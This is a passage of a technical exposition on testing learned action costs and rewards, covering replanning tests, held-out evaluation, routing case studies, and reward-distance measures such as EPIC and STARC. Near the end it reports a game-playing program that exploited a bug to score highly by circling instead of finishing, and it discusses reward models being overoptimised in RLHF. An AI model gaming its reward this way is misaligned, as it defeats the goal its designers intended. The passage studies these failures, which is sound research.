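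For the refinement task, the algorithm started from the costs in the original planning tasks and changed them as little as possible. The baseline left them unchanged. On sets of 10 plans, the ordinary version with k = 1,000 again did well, scoring 0.83 in Grid and 1.00 in Barman, compared with 0.40 and 0.20 for the baseline. In Transport, it scored 0.28 with k = 100, compared with 0.07 for the baseline and 0.16 for LACFIPᵏ without existing costs. In Openstacks, the refined costs made no plans optimal for any set size, while the unchanged costs made 1% to 3% optimal.

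### Running times

The baseline always took less than 10 seconds. LACFIPᵏ's running time depends mostly on k. When k is small, SymK finds the alternatives within a few seconds and the integer program takes most of the time. From k = 1,000 upwards, finding the alternatives takes longer than solving the integer program, and on some sets SymK used the whole 1,800 seconds before the program could start.

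More observed plans also slow the algorithm down. In Grid, two runs timed out on sets of 10 plans, and 12 timed out on sets of 100. When LACFIPᵏ computed ordinary cost functions without existing costs, no run finished in Openstacks or Transport with k = 1,000, or in Barman with k = 10,000. Morales and colleagues conclude that LACFIPᵏ can achieve good results in a few seconds with a low k. The table supports this for 10 Barman plans, but in Grid only the low values of k fall below the baseline.

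Testing the learned costs takes much less computation than learning them. At level 1, the planner only has to find the optimal cost of each task once, so 50 runs are enough to check 1,000 plans.

### Plans that no agent chose

Unlike the driver example, the experiments have no agent with hidden costs. SymK had to find 100 different plans for each task, so most of them may be suboptimal. The refinement baseline scores the tasks' original costs, so it shows how many of the observed plans are optimal under those costs. The share is 37% to 46% in Grid, 6% to 20% in Barman, at most 7% in Transport and at most 3% in Openstacks.

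The original costs, which define the tasks, are the closest thing this experiment has to true costs, yet the learned costs often score far higher. In Grid, refinement doubled the share of optimal plans in sets of 10 by moving away from the original costs. The algorithm worked as Morales and colleagues designed it to, making as many of the given plans optimal as it could. But when those plans include detours that nobody preferred, a higher score means that the learned costs make more of the detours optimal.

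The low scores on large sets are equally weak evidence about real agents. A driver does not normally make 20 different trips between the same two places, ranked from best to twentieth best. Real trips might conflict much less than these plans do, or for other reasons, such as traffic.

A simulation with hidden costs would be more informative. The experimenter chooses the costs, generates one optimal plan for each task and gives the algorithm only the plans. The chosen costs make every plan optimal, so the algorithm should score 100%, and any lower score is due to the algorithm. The experimenter could then replace a known share of the plans with worse ones and check whether those are the plans the algorithm fails to reproduce. Neither version would test predictions on new tasks, and Morales and colleagues report no held-out tasks either.

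### Comparing the numbers directly

Even in a simulation, comparing the learned costs with the hidden ones is a poor test, because very different costs can lead to the same choices. On the small map, doubling the hidden costs and then shifting B by 1 changes every cost except that of B–C. An observer who learned the resulting costs would get only one out of five right, even though those costs rank the routes for every trip correctly. An observer who got every cost right except that of B–D, which it set to 1, would score four out of five but send the driver the wrong way to D.

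Dividing the costs by a common factor before comparing them removes differences of scale but not shifts. A better comparison uses quantities that shifts don't affect, such as how much the driver saves by avoiding the direct road. The experimenter can also compute regret under the hidden costs, as Mandi and colleagues did for their predicted costs.

A similar problem affects tests of the rest of a planning model. Researchers have mainly evaluated NLOCM and LVCP, the systems that learn from labelled totals, by comparing the learned model with the original piece by piece. They score the match by precision, the share of the learned model's parts that also appear in the original, and recall, the share of the original's parts that the system recovered. Morales and colleagues report that Behnke and Bercher, and separately Garrido and Gragera, criticised such scores in 2024 because they don't capture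 how the two models relate in meaning.

For example, suppose a learned model of the small map requires that the car is not at B before it takes the road A–B. The original has no such precondition, so precision falls, but both models allow exactly the same plans because a car at A is never at B. A model that omits the requirement that the car be at A also differs from the original in one precondition, but it lets the car reach B from anywhere. The piece-by-piece score penalizes the two errors about equally, whereas checking which plans each model allows would distinguish them.

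### Testing whether any costs of the assumed kind could fit

A failed replanning test may mean that the observer picked the wrong costs, or that no costs of the kind it assumed would pass. The difference matters most when the observer assumes a formula for the costs, such as a weighted sum of a road's length and its number of junctions, instead of learning a separate cost for each action.

Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, developed a way to test such a formula. They work on human movement, where researchers often assume that a person minimises some mixture of quantities, such as the energy a movement takes and how jerky it is. If f₁, …, fₘ are the candidate quantities for a movement x, the assumed cost is

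f(x) = α₁f₁(x) + … + αₘfₘ(x),

where the weights α are at least 0 and add up to 1. Given an observed movement y, the basic test asks whether any weights make y optimal. Since y is known, only the weights are unknown. If each fⱼ is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, and nothing restricts the movement, then y is optimal exactly when the slope of the mixture at y is zero:

α₁∇f₁(y) + … + αₘ∇fₘ(y) = 0.

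This condition is linear in the weights, so a linear program can check whether any weights satisfy it. Limits on the movement, such as how far a joint can bend, add unknowns for a given y, but the problem is still a linear program.

Measured movements almost never pass an exact test. Joint angles at the hip, for example, can be wrong by several degrees when someone walks. Bečanović and colleagues therefore also look for the distance between y and the nearest movement that is optimal under some choice of weights:

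p\* = min ‖y − x‖².

Suppose a single number x describes the movement and the candidate costs are x² and (x − 10)². The weighted mixture is smallest at x = 10α₂, so the optimal movement can be anywhere from 0 to 10. An observed value of 4 fits exactly, with α₂ = 0.4. An observed value of 12 is 2 away from the nearest possible optimum, so the smallest squared error is p\* = 4. If the measurements are accurate to within 0.1, measurement error can't explain that gap, and the researcher needs different candidate costs.

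The distance is easier to interpret than the usual measure, which is how badly the observed movement violates the optimality conditions. Bečanović and colleagues point out that a good value for that measure can vary wildly from problem to problem. When several movements are optimal under the same weights, they use the one closest to y, so ties don't count against the weights, as in level 1 of the replanning test.

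Computing p\* exactly is usually intractable, so they bound it from both sides. Any movement that is optimal under some weights gives an upper bound, and for convex quadratic costs a relaxed version of the problem gives a lower bound. Only the lower bound can prove that the candidate costs are inadequate. A large upper bound may just mean that the search missed better weights, just as one failed replanning test doesn't show that every cost function would fail.

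The basic test carries over to plans. Let f(π) list the total length of a route, its number of junctions and any other features. The observer looks for weights w, at least 0 and adding up to 1, such that

w·f(π) ≤ w·f(π′)

for every observed plan π and each of its alternatives π′. If a linear program finds no such weights, then no choice of weights will make all the observed plans optimal, whichever learning method the observer uses.

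Suppose a driver can take three routes to a town. The first is 2 km long with 20 junctions, the second is 20 km long with 2 junctions, and the third is 12 km long with 12 junctions. The driver takes the third. No weighting of distance and junctions makes this route the cheapest, even though neither of the others is better in both respects. With weights of 0.5 each, the driver's route costs 12 and the other two cost 11 each. Any other weights that sum to 1 leave the driver's route at 12 and make one of the other two cheaper than 11, so the driver's route always costs at least 9% more than the cheapest.

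The driver may care about a third feature, such as the view. Or the driver may dislike extremes and choose the route whose larger number is smallest. That number is 12 for the chosen route and 20 for each of the others. A weighted sum cannot represent this preference. Bečanović and colleagues extend their method to candidates defined as the maximum of several functions, which could represent it.

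To narrow down the cause, the observer can repeat the test with a separate cost for each road. If the test passes, road costs can explain the observed plans, and the formula probably lacks a feature or combines its features in the wrong way. If it fails again, adding features of single roads won't help, and the observer should look for mistakes in the record, missing goals or more than one driver.

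Each feature the observer adds makes the test easier to pass. If there are as many independent features as roads, and the weights can be negative, the formula can produce any set of road costs, so it rules out no more than giving each road its own cost would. An observer who adds features until the observed plans pass has used those plans to choose both the formula and the weights, and so needs other plans to test the result.

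## Checking the learned costs on new tasks

The smallest costs that fit the driver's trip from A to C are 2 for A–C and 1 for every other road. These costs give the wrong route for a new trip from A to D. The planner returns A–B–D, which costs 5 under the hidden costs, while the driver takes A–B–C–D, which costs 3. The regret is 2, or two thirds of the optimal cost.

Two of the learned costs are wrong. A–C should cost 3 and B–D should cost 4. Correcting A–C alone would not change the planner's route, but correcting B–D alone would leave the driver's route tied with A–C–D. The serious error is therefore in the cost of B–D. No plan from A to C uses that road, so replanning the original trip could not have revealed the error.

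The observer could have known in advance that the prediction was a guess. The cost of A–B–D minus the cost of the driver's route is BD − BC − CD, and a linear program can find the smallest and largest values of this difference among all the costs that fit the observed plans. If every road costs between 1 and 5, A–B–D could cost anywhere from 8 units less to 3 units more than the driver's route. When the range includes both negative and positive values, the observed plans don't determine which route the agent prefers.

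### Setting up a held-out test

A held-out task is one whose observed plans the observer did not use for learning. The observer should set aside whole tasks rather than individual plans. A commuter may drive the same way to work 200 times a year, and a random split of those trips would put the same task in both the learning and test sets, so a program that only stored the routes would score 100%.

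The best way to split the tasks depends on what the costs are for. An observer who wants to predict trips to new places should hold out destinations, and one who wants to predict other people's trips should hold out drivers. If the costs have to work during roadworks, the test should include a changed network, because some errors only appear there. For instance, costs of 4 for A–C, 3 for B–D and 1 for the other roads gave wrong predictions only when B–C closed. The observer can't usually close a road, but can learn the costs from trips before a closure and test them on trips during it.

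Some held-out tasks are too easy to be useful. Three of the six possible trips on the small map (A to B, B to C and C to D) have only one route, so any costs would predict them correctly. The smallest learned costs predict four of the six trips correctly, provided the tie on the trip to C is resolved in favour of the correct route. Without the three single-route trips, the score is one out of three.

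We also need something to compare a score with, so the table shows how several methods do on the trip from A to D, where the driver takes A–B–C–D. The estimates come from the navigation service, and the observer refined them by making the smallest change that fits the trip to C. In the last row, the observer uses no costs and repeats the driver's recorded move at each place, or takes the only road out if there is no record. Overlap is the number of roads that the predicted and actual routes share, divided by the number that appear in either.

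| Method | Predicted route | Exact match | Overlap | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All roads cost 1 | A–B–D or A–C–D | no | 0.25 | 2 or 1 |
| Smallest learned costs | A–B–D | no | 0.25 | 2 |
| Existing estimates | A–C–D | no | 0.25 | 1 |
| Refined estimates | A–B–C–D or A–C–D | yes or no | 1 or 0.25 | 0 or 1 |
| Copying the driver | A–B–C–D | yes | 1 | 0 |

Copying the recorded trip does best, partly by luck, because only one road continues from C. If C had a second exit, the recorded trip would give no basis for choosing between them. Learning the costs is worthwhile if they predict behaviour better than copying does when the destination or the network changes, so the test should include copying as a baseline.

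### What each measure misses

Exact match becomes harder as plans get longer. If a planner has an independent 97% chance of getting each turn right, it reproduces a whole 20-turn route only 54% of the time. Exact match also scores a detour around one block the same as a drive through the wrong city, and it can penalise a different route that has the same cost for the agent.

Overlap gives partial credit but ignores costs. In the table, A–B–D and A–C–D have the same overlap with the driver's route, but one has twice the regret. Overlap also ignores the order in which the agent uses the roads, which matters on a delivery round.

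The observer needs the agent's true costs to calculate regret. Calculating it with the learned costs would always give 0, because the planner's plan minimises those costs. For real agents, the observer has to rely on match and overlap, or on a substitute such as measured driving time, which may not be what the agent minimises.

In a simulation, the experimenter can calculate all of these. In *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023) took a real delivery problem with 200 customers and 15 vehicles and used actual driving times as the hidden costs. They created new tasks by shuffling the customers' delivery times, computed the best routes, and gave their program only the routes for 50 of these tasks. On other tasks, they measured how much the predicted routes differed from the best ones and how much longer they took to drive. Their algorithm,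 which started from straight-line distances, clearly outperformed two earlier ones.

The observer should also report how uncertain the score is. With 100 independent held-out tasks and a score of about 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. If a few drivers made most of the trips, the real uncertainty is larger, and the observer can estimate it by repeatedly resampling drivers rather than trips. It also helps to report how many predictions depend on costs that the observed plans do not determine, as the prediction for A to D did.

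### Taxi drivers and Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues evaluated their maximum entropy method using about 13,000 trips by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too roundabout or too noisy, trained the method on a fifth of the rest, and tested it on the remaining 7,403. Each method predicted a trip's route from its start and destination. The cost of a route depended on 22 features, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of left turns, so the learned costs also applied to roads absent from the training trips.

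Fifteen years later, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* compared the same types of methods on car trips in nine metropolitan areas, including Syracuse and Manila. All the learned costs in the table are weighted sums of road features. The third method assumes that the driver chooses each road based on the best route that can follow it.

| Method | Taxis: distance shared | Taxis: at least 90% shared | Google: exact match |
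|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | 40.3% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% | 42.4% |
| Road-by-road choice | 77.7% | 50.8% | 45.2% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | 45.2% |

Both studies found that learned costs predict routes better than driving time does, and that treating the driver's choices as partly random works better than requiring a margin. Maximum entropy did better than road-by-road choice in the taxi study, but not on the Google data. The taxi study's fastest-route baseline was weaker than Google's because it used only each road's speed category.

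In the Google study, the kind of costs a method could learn mattered more than the choice of method. The team's own method treats the next few choices as random and assumes the best route after that. With weighted features, it matched 45.5% of car trips exactly. Giving every road its own adjustment raised this to 49.3%, and adding a neural network that computes costs from road features raised it to 50.3%. An adjustment for one road can't improve the cost of another road that no training trip used or avoided. But the team started from existing costs, based on driving time and hand-tuned penalties, so such a road could keep a reasonable cost. The refined estimates avoided the worst mistake on the trip to D in the same way.

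The results sometimes depended on the measure. Going from weighted features to separate adjustments improved exact match, but it raised the average negative log-likelihood, a penalty for assigning low probabilities to the drivers' actual routes, from 3.9 to 26.7. The adjusted costs were therefore better for recommending one route but much worse for estimating how likely each route was. Adding the neural network reduced the penalty to 2.9. In the worldwide test, overlap rose from 65% for the fastest route to 72% for the learned costs, a gain of 7 points compared with 11 for exact match.

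The Google team split a two-week record by date, so a commuter's daily trip could appear in both halves. The test measures how well the costs predict next week's traffic on the same roads, which is what a navigation service needs. It doesn't measure how well they work for unfamiliar trips. All the trips came from people using active navigation, some of whom may have followed a suggested route they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

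In a harder transfer test, the team learned separate costs for each region, and accuracy fell when it used one region's costs in another. The team attributes the drop to local preferences, though errors in the map data, like the one in Nottingham, could also contribute.

A follow-up study, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), used the taxi data to predict a driver's next turn and to infer the destination from the first part of a trip. Inferring the destination is a useful extra test because the costs have to account for how drivers heading to different places would start their trips differently.

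### Amazon delivery rounds

In 2021, Amazon held a competition to predict the order in which experienced drivers make their deliveries. It released 6,112 rounds from five American metropolitan areas for training and used 3,072 others for testing. On each round, the driver starts at a depot, visits a given set of stops, often more than a hundred, and returns. The stops change from one round to the next, so a model has to produce new plans for the test rounds.

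Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues later applied their method to these data. They learned costs for moving between delivery zones rather than between stops, because Amazon had altered the stops' coordinates for privacy. This loses little, because consecutive stops are in the same zone about 85% of the time. For a new round, the program first finds the order of zones with the lowest total learned cost, then the fastest order of stops within that sequence. If a zone never appeared in training, the program uses the straight-line distance between zone centres as the cost.

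Amazon's score combines differences in the order of stops with differences in travel time, and lower is better. With learned zone costs alone, the score was 0.0535, which would have placed 11th among the 48 finalists. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues then noticed that drivers tended to follow the pattern of Amazon's zone labels, and added penalties for leaving an area or region early and for jumping between distant labels. The score improved to 0.0302, which would have placed second. They changed the learning algorithm at the same time, so we can't tell how much the penalties contributed. Unlike the original contestants, they also had the published test rounds and the other teams' reports.

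The winning entry looked up similar past rounds and required the new round to follow patterns in their order, rather than learning costs. On these data, at least, this sophisticated form of copying was a strong competitor even for new sets of stops, probably because the drivers kept returning to the same zones.

The learned costs are compact and needed little data. With a fifth of the training rounds, the score was still 0.0334. The predictions were also fairly stable, since random changes of about 1% in the costs worsened the score by 4%.

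The result looks less impressive when measured by the share of zones in the wrong position in the predicted order, which averaged about 32%. In one example with an error of this size, the Amazon score was still only 0.0117, because the misplaced zones were close together. Counting positions can be too harsh, since moving the first of 20 zones to the end puts all 20 in the wrong position. But a driver who has to reach a particular customer by noon may care about an error that barely affects the Amazon score.

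### Production plans at Dow

Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, applied the same idea to a plant owned by the chemical company Dow. The plant makes eight products in a fixed order, and planners decide how many batches of each to make before switching to the next. The physical limits and business rules are known, but no one had written down how the planners balance their aims.

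After interviewing a planner, Dixit and colleagues proposed seven costs. These were the cost of holding stock, four penalties for having too much or too little stock at the start or end of a production run, and penalties for irregular production cycles and for idle time. They used constraint generation to look for weights that minimised the excess cost of the observed plans. They randomly split 70 plans, each covering 200 time periods, into 50 for learning and 20 for testing, and did this five times.

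The baseline minimised only the cost of holding stock, the one cost the company could easily quantify, and it kept far less stock than the planners did. Adding the stock penalties reduced the error in predicted stock levels, and adding the other two penalties reduced it further. In the full model, the learned weight on holding costs was zero.

The test may have been easier than it looks. Planners regularly revise their plans as new orders arrive, so two consecutive plans can cover many of the same periods. A random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Testing on the most recent months would better show how well the model predicts future plans. The study also lacks a copying baseline, such as reusing the plan from the most similar past situation.

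Dixit and colleagues then asked an expert planner about the results, which few other studies have done. They drew eleven conclusions from the learned weights, and the planner confirmed nine. For example, the planner agreed that running out of stock is worse than having too much, and that planners don't calculate holding costs.

One rejected conclusion was that planners care more about stock at the end of a production run than at the start. The planner said that if anything the start matters more, because there is still time to change the end. When Dixit and colleagues let the weights vary over the planning period, the weight for the start became the larger of the two, consistent with what the planner had said. The other rejected conclusion was that planners weigh idle time against stock levels. The planner said they almost never consider leaving the plant idle. The recorded plans contained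 a few short gaps, perhaps for reasons outside the model, and the program had to lower the penalty on idle time to fit them.

The seven-cost model predicted held-out plans better than the simpler models did, but two of the conclusions drawn from its weights were wrong. Testing on held-out plans couldn't reveal the mistake about idle time if those plans contained the same unexplained gaps. The planner's answers are useful because they come from outside the data, although people don't always describe their own decisions accurately.

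### Comparing cost functions without replanning

A replanning test covers only the tasks the experimenter thought to include. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the program learns to rank A first, C second and B last. The program does what the user wants while A is available, but when A becomes unavailable it chooses C, the user's last choice.

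In a simulation, the true costs are known, so the experimenter can directly measure the distance between the true and learned cost functions, after removing the effects of scaling and shifts.

On the small map, removing the shifts leaves two numbers, which are how much more A–C costs than going through B and how much more B–D costs than going through C. Under the hidden costs, they are 1 and 2. Dividing each pair of numbers by its length (the square root of the sum of their squares) removes the scale. The table gives the distance between each resulting pair and the pair obtained in the same way from the hidden costs. This distance can range from 0 to 2.

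| Costs | Extra cost of A–C | Extra cost of B–D | Distance from hidden costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden costs doubled, then B shifted by 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| A–C costs 4, B–D costs 3, the rest 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Smallest learned costs | 0 | −1 | 1.95 |

The distance is 0 for the doubled and shifted costs, as it should be. It is 0.63 for the costs that fail only when B–C closes, so this comparison detects the problem even while B–C is open. For the smallest learned costs, the distance is close to its maximum, because they make B–D a shortcut when it should be a detour.

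For reward functions, Gleave and colleagues proposed a measure called EPIC. It removes potential shaping by subtracting certain average rewards, and then calculates the correlation ρ between the two results over a chosen set of transitions, or moves from one state to another. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2),

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. They also proved a limit on the regret from optimising the wrong reward:

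regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward and γ is the discount factor. K measures how well the chosen transitions cover those that the two optimal policies make. If the policies often make a move that is rare in the chosen set, K is large and the bound is weak. Even if the set includes every transition equally often, K can be as high as the number of actions times the square of the number of states, or 40,000 for 100 states and four actions. The bound ensures that regret approaches zero as the distance does, but it may be too loose to be useful in practice.

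Gleave and colleagues showed why coverage matters in an experiment where an agent had to move around a wall to reach a goal. They built a reward, Mirage, that matched the true one except near a distant point, where it was higher than at the goal. An expert's path never went near that point, so the distance between the two rewards, measured on the expert's moves, was only 0.00005. But a policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4 under the true reward, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. When the moves came from a mixture of expert and random behaviour, the distance was 0.40, which correctly indicated a problem.

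Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of measures with stronger guarantees. Like the small-map calculation, a STARC measure removes changes that can't affect the ranking of policies, scales the rewards to the same size and measures the distance between them. It takes account of what actions do in a particular environment, whereas EPIC does not. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under the true reward R₁, and J₂(π) the same under the learned reward R₂. Skalse and colleagues prove that, whenever the learned reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁,

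J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂),

where U is a fixed constant for the environment and d is the distance. The limit applies to any change of policy that looks like an improvement under the learned reward, not only to a move all the way to its optimum. They also prove a matching lower limit, so a large distance means that some apparent improvement would do serious harm.

EPIC doesn't provide a limit of this kind, because it measures regret relative to the overall size of the reward rather than to the difference between the best and worst policies. If a reward is large but almost the same for every policy, a regret that is small relative to the reward's size can still be most of that difference.

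Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with actual regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable STARC measure. The estimates were less accurate in a simulated robot-arm task with continuous movement. A reward equivalent to the true one should have had a distance of 0 from it, but random sampling gave 0.90. This was still smaller than the distances for rewards with a second target or random values, so the measure may be safer for comparing rewards than as an absolute score.

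With a real driver, there is no true cost function to compare with. The observer could learn costs from different drivers' trips or by different methods, and measure how closely the results agree. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a large group of similar results is more likely to be correct. But methods that all give unused roads a low cost would agree about B–D even if they were wrong.

### Why a small average error can lead to a large regret

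Suppose the observer has measurements of the cost of each road that drivers use, and learns a cost function that fits these measurements closely on average. Drivers rarely use high-cost roads, so errors on those roads hardly affect the average, but a planner using the learned costs can still choose those roads.

For example, suppose B–D accounts for one of 1,000 recorded road uses, and every learned cost is right except B–D's, which is 1 instead of 4. The average error is only 0.003, but the planner sends the driver from A to D along A–B–D, with a regret of 2. More trips by the same drivers won't help much if they keep avoiding that road and the learning method still fits the average.

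To see what would guarantee a low regret, let c be the true costs and ĉ the learned ones. Let π\* be the best plan and π̂ the planner's choice. Since π̂ is the cheapest plan under the learned costs,

regret ≤ [c(π̂) − ĉ(π̂)] + [ĉ(π\*) − c(π\*)].

The first bracket is the amount by which the learned costs underestimate the planner's plan, and the second is the amount by which they overestimate the best plan. For the trip to D, the brackets are 3 and 0. If the average error in the data is e, and every road that appears in only one of the two plans makes up at least a share p of the data, it follows that

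regret ≤ e / p.

In the example, this limit is 0.003 / 0.001 = 3. If B–D never appears in the data, p is 0 and there is no limit. So a low average error is enough only when the data cover the roads the planner will choose, and the observer often doesn't know in advance which roads those are.

Choosing the lowest-cost plan also tends to select underestimates. Suppose a driver's usual route costs 10 and each of 1,000 unfamiliar routes costs 12. The observer knows the cost of the usual route, but the estimates for the others have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. About 23 of the unfamiliar routes will have estimates below 10, so the planner will almost certainly choose one of them, even though a typical estimate is accurate.

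The same problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a reward model on people's judgements of a language model's answers and then train the language model to earn a high reward. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the answers change during this training, but the reward model was fitted to the earlier ones. If the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, the process may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore evaluates a learned reward by the true reward of the policy it produces, not by how well it predicts ratings on the original data.

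A learned reward can also fail when someone uses it to train a new agent from scratch. In the experiment with the wall, Gleave and colleagues tested two versions of a method that trains a reward and a policy together. The policies trained this way scored −5.4 and −5.1 under the true reward, close to the best result, but new policies trained on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were accurate enough on the moves that the original policies made, but not on those that a new policy tried while learning. McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, study such failures in other tasks and point out that many evaluations test only the agent trained alongside the reward.

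An observer who knows where the costs will be used can take that into account while learning them. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers an expert in one environment and a program that must act in another, with data on how actions work in both. If the program learns the reward first and then plans with it, a small error in the reward causes a proportional error in the plan. Solving both problems together removes this direct effect, although errors from limited data remain. The guarantee for the combined method holds only if the expert's data cover the states and actions that matter in the new environment.

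The trip from A to C fails this condition for a driver going to D because it provides no information about B–D. A recorded trip from B to D through C would provide some. A strict cost function would then give B–D a cost of at least 3, and the planner would no longer choose A–B–D.

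## Treating learned costs as an agent's values

A cost function that predicts the driver's routes on new trips is a good model of what the driver does. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often hope to go further and infer what people want from how they behave, so that a machine can pursue it for them. Their results apply to learned action costs too, because the two problems have much the same mathematics.

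### How the two problems differ

| | Cost learning | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of actions | Certain | Often uncertain |
| Goal | Known, and different for each plan | Part of the unknown reward |
| What has a cost or reward | Actions | States, in Ng and Russell's version |
| What the observer sees | Whole plans for particular tasks | A policy, or journeys that follow one |
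| Later costs or rewards | Count in full | Usually count for less |

The difference in goals matters most for learning values. The observer of the small map already knows that the driver wants to reach C, and learns only what the driver prefers to avoid on the way. No set of learned road costs can explain why the driver goes to C. In inverse reinforcement learning, one reward function has to explain both the destination and the route.

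Rewards for states are also less flexible than costs for actions. Suppose the observer could assign costs only to the places the driver enters. The route through B would cost B + C and the direct road would cost C, so the driver's route would be optimal only if B cost 0 or less. The observer would have to conclude that the driver likes B, when in fact the driver is avoiding a bad direct road. Treating each road as a state the car passes through solves this problem.

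### Ng and Russell's inequalities

Ng and Russell label the actions so that the agent takes action 1 in every state. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives their condition for this policy to be optimal:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

R lists the reward of each state, γ is the discount factor and I is the identity matrix. Each row of P₁ gives the probabilities of the next state after action 1, and Pₐ does the same for action a. The inverse matrix is a compact way of writing a sum over time:

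(I − γP₁)⁻¹R = R + γP₁R + γ²P₁²R + …

This adds the reward now, the expected reward one step later, and so on, to give V, the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it keeps to its policy. The condition therefore becomes P₁V ≥ PₐV, which means that in every state, the agent's own action must lead to a next state at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would. The current state's reward doesn't appear because the agent collects it whichever action it takes, as the derivation in Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows.

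Now suppose that all outcomes are certain, nothing is discounted and the trip ends at the goal. Each row of P₁ and Pₐ then contains a single 1, which picks out the next state. Treat each road as a state whose reward is minus its cost, and give the places a reward of 0. From A, the driver enters the road A–B, and the rewards along the rest of the trip to C add up to −AB − BC. The other action leads onto the direct road, with a total of −AC. Ng and Russell's condition at A is therefore

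−AB − BC ≥ −AC,

or AB + BC ≤ AC, which is the plan inequality for this trip. For the trip to D through B and C, the conditions at A and B are

AB + BC + CD ≤ AC + CD,

BC + CD ≤ BD.

The observer had already found both by comparing whole routes.

The same works for any task. Let L(s) be the cost of the rest of the agent's plan from state s. For an action a that leads from s to t, the condition is

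L(s) ≤ c(a) + L(t).

This compares the agent's plan with one that departs from it for a single action and then returns to the agent's policy. The L values are the numbers attached to places in the earlier road-map method, counted from the destination, so one inequality for each state and action again covers every alternative plan.

Computing L requires knowing what the agent would do in every state. A shortest trip between opposite corners of the 10 by 10 grid visits only 19 of the 100 positions, so it shows nothing about the agent's choices at the other 81. Someone who sees only a plan must either compare whole plans or treat the missing L values as additional unknowns.

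A reward of 0 in every state always satisfies Ng and Russell's condition, whereas Morales and colleagues rule out the equivalent, zero costs, by requiring every action to cost at least 1. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell chose the reward that puts the agent's action furthest ahead of the next-best one, with a penalty for large rewards. Choosing the strict cost function with the smallest total is similar. When they had only sample journeys, Ng and Russell computed the best policy under the current reward, then chose a new reward under which the agent had to beat that policy, and repeated. Constraint generation repeats almost the same steps.

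### Matching the agent without learning its reward

Four years later, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) had the more modest aim of building a program that performs as well as an expert, even if it never learns the expert's reward. They noted that they could drive competently but couldn't confidently write down a reward function for driving well.

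They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state, φ(s), such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of these features that it produces on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

If the true weights are w, a policy's expected reward is w·μ(π). Let μ_E be the expert's feature expectations. For any weights with length at most 1,

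|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖.

If a program's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, its expected reward is also within ε of the expert's, whatever the true weights are.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, then adds the best policy for those weights to its list. It stops when the margin falls to ε. The maximum number of rounds depends on the number of features, the discount factor and ε, but not on the number of states. When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the listed policies comes within ε of the expert's feature expectations, and the program follows this mixture by choosing a policy at random before each journey.

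The driver went from A to C through B on nine trips out of ten. A program that took each route as often as the driver did would match the driver's average road use, so its average cost would equal the driver's under any road costs. But it would also repeat the direct trip, even if the driver had taken that road by mistake, and matching would give it no basis for choosing between routes if someone closed B–C. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reports that a later game-theoretic version of the method can find a policy that may outperform the human.

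### From predicting choices to learning values

Researchers usually trace inverse reinforcement learning to Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Cao and colleagues note that Russell had already recognised the ambiguity of rewards in that paper. Rawat and Rust report that Ng and Russell intended the method both for modelling how animals and people learn and for giving an artificial agent a reward to pursue.

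The second use became a proposal for AI safety. People find it hard to state their aims precisely enough for a machine, but they would not have to if the machine could learn the intended reward by watching them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with a program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The program exploited a bug and got a high score by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course.

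This proposal assumes that costs that reproduce what the driver did are also what the driver cares about. A machine that decides which road to build for the driver needs this assumption, but a navigation service doesn't, because it only has to predict or suggest routes. The freedom to scale and shift costs is mostly harmless here. The more serious problem is that the observer has assumed, without checking, that the driver was minimising costs.

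The table gives three explanations of the trip A–B–C.

| Explanation | AB | BC | AC | How the driver chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost minimiser | 1 | 1 | 3 | Lowest total (2 against 3) |
| Cost maximiser | −1 | −1 | −3 | Highest total (−2 against −3) |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | 0 | The usual route, whatever it costs |

Positive costs can also explain the trip if the driver maximises cost. If every road costs 1, a driver who wants the highest-cost route without loops will take A–B–C to C and A–B–C–D to D. This explains both of the driver's trips without any learned costs.

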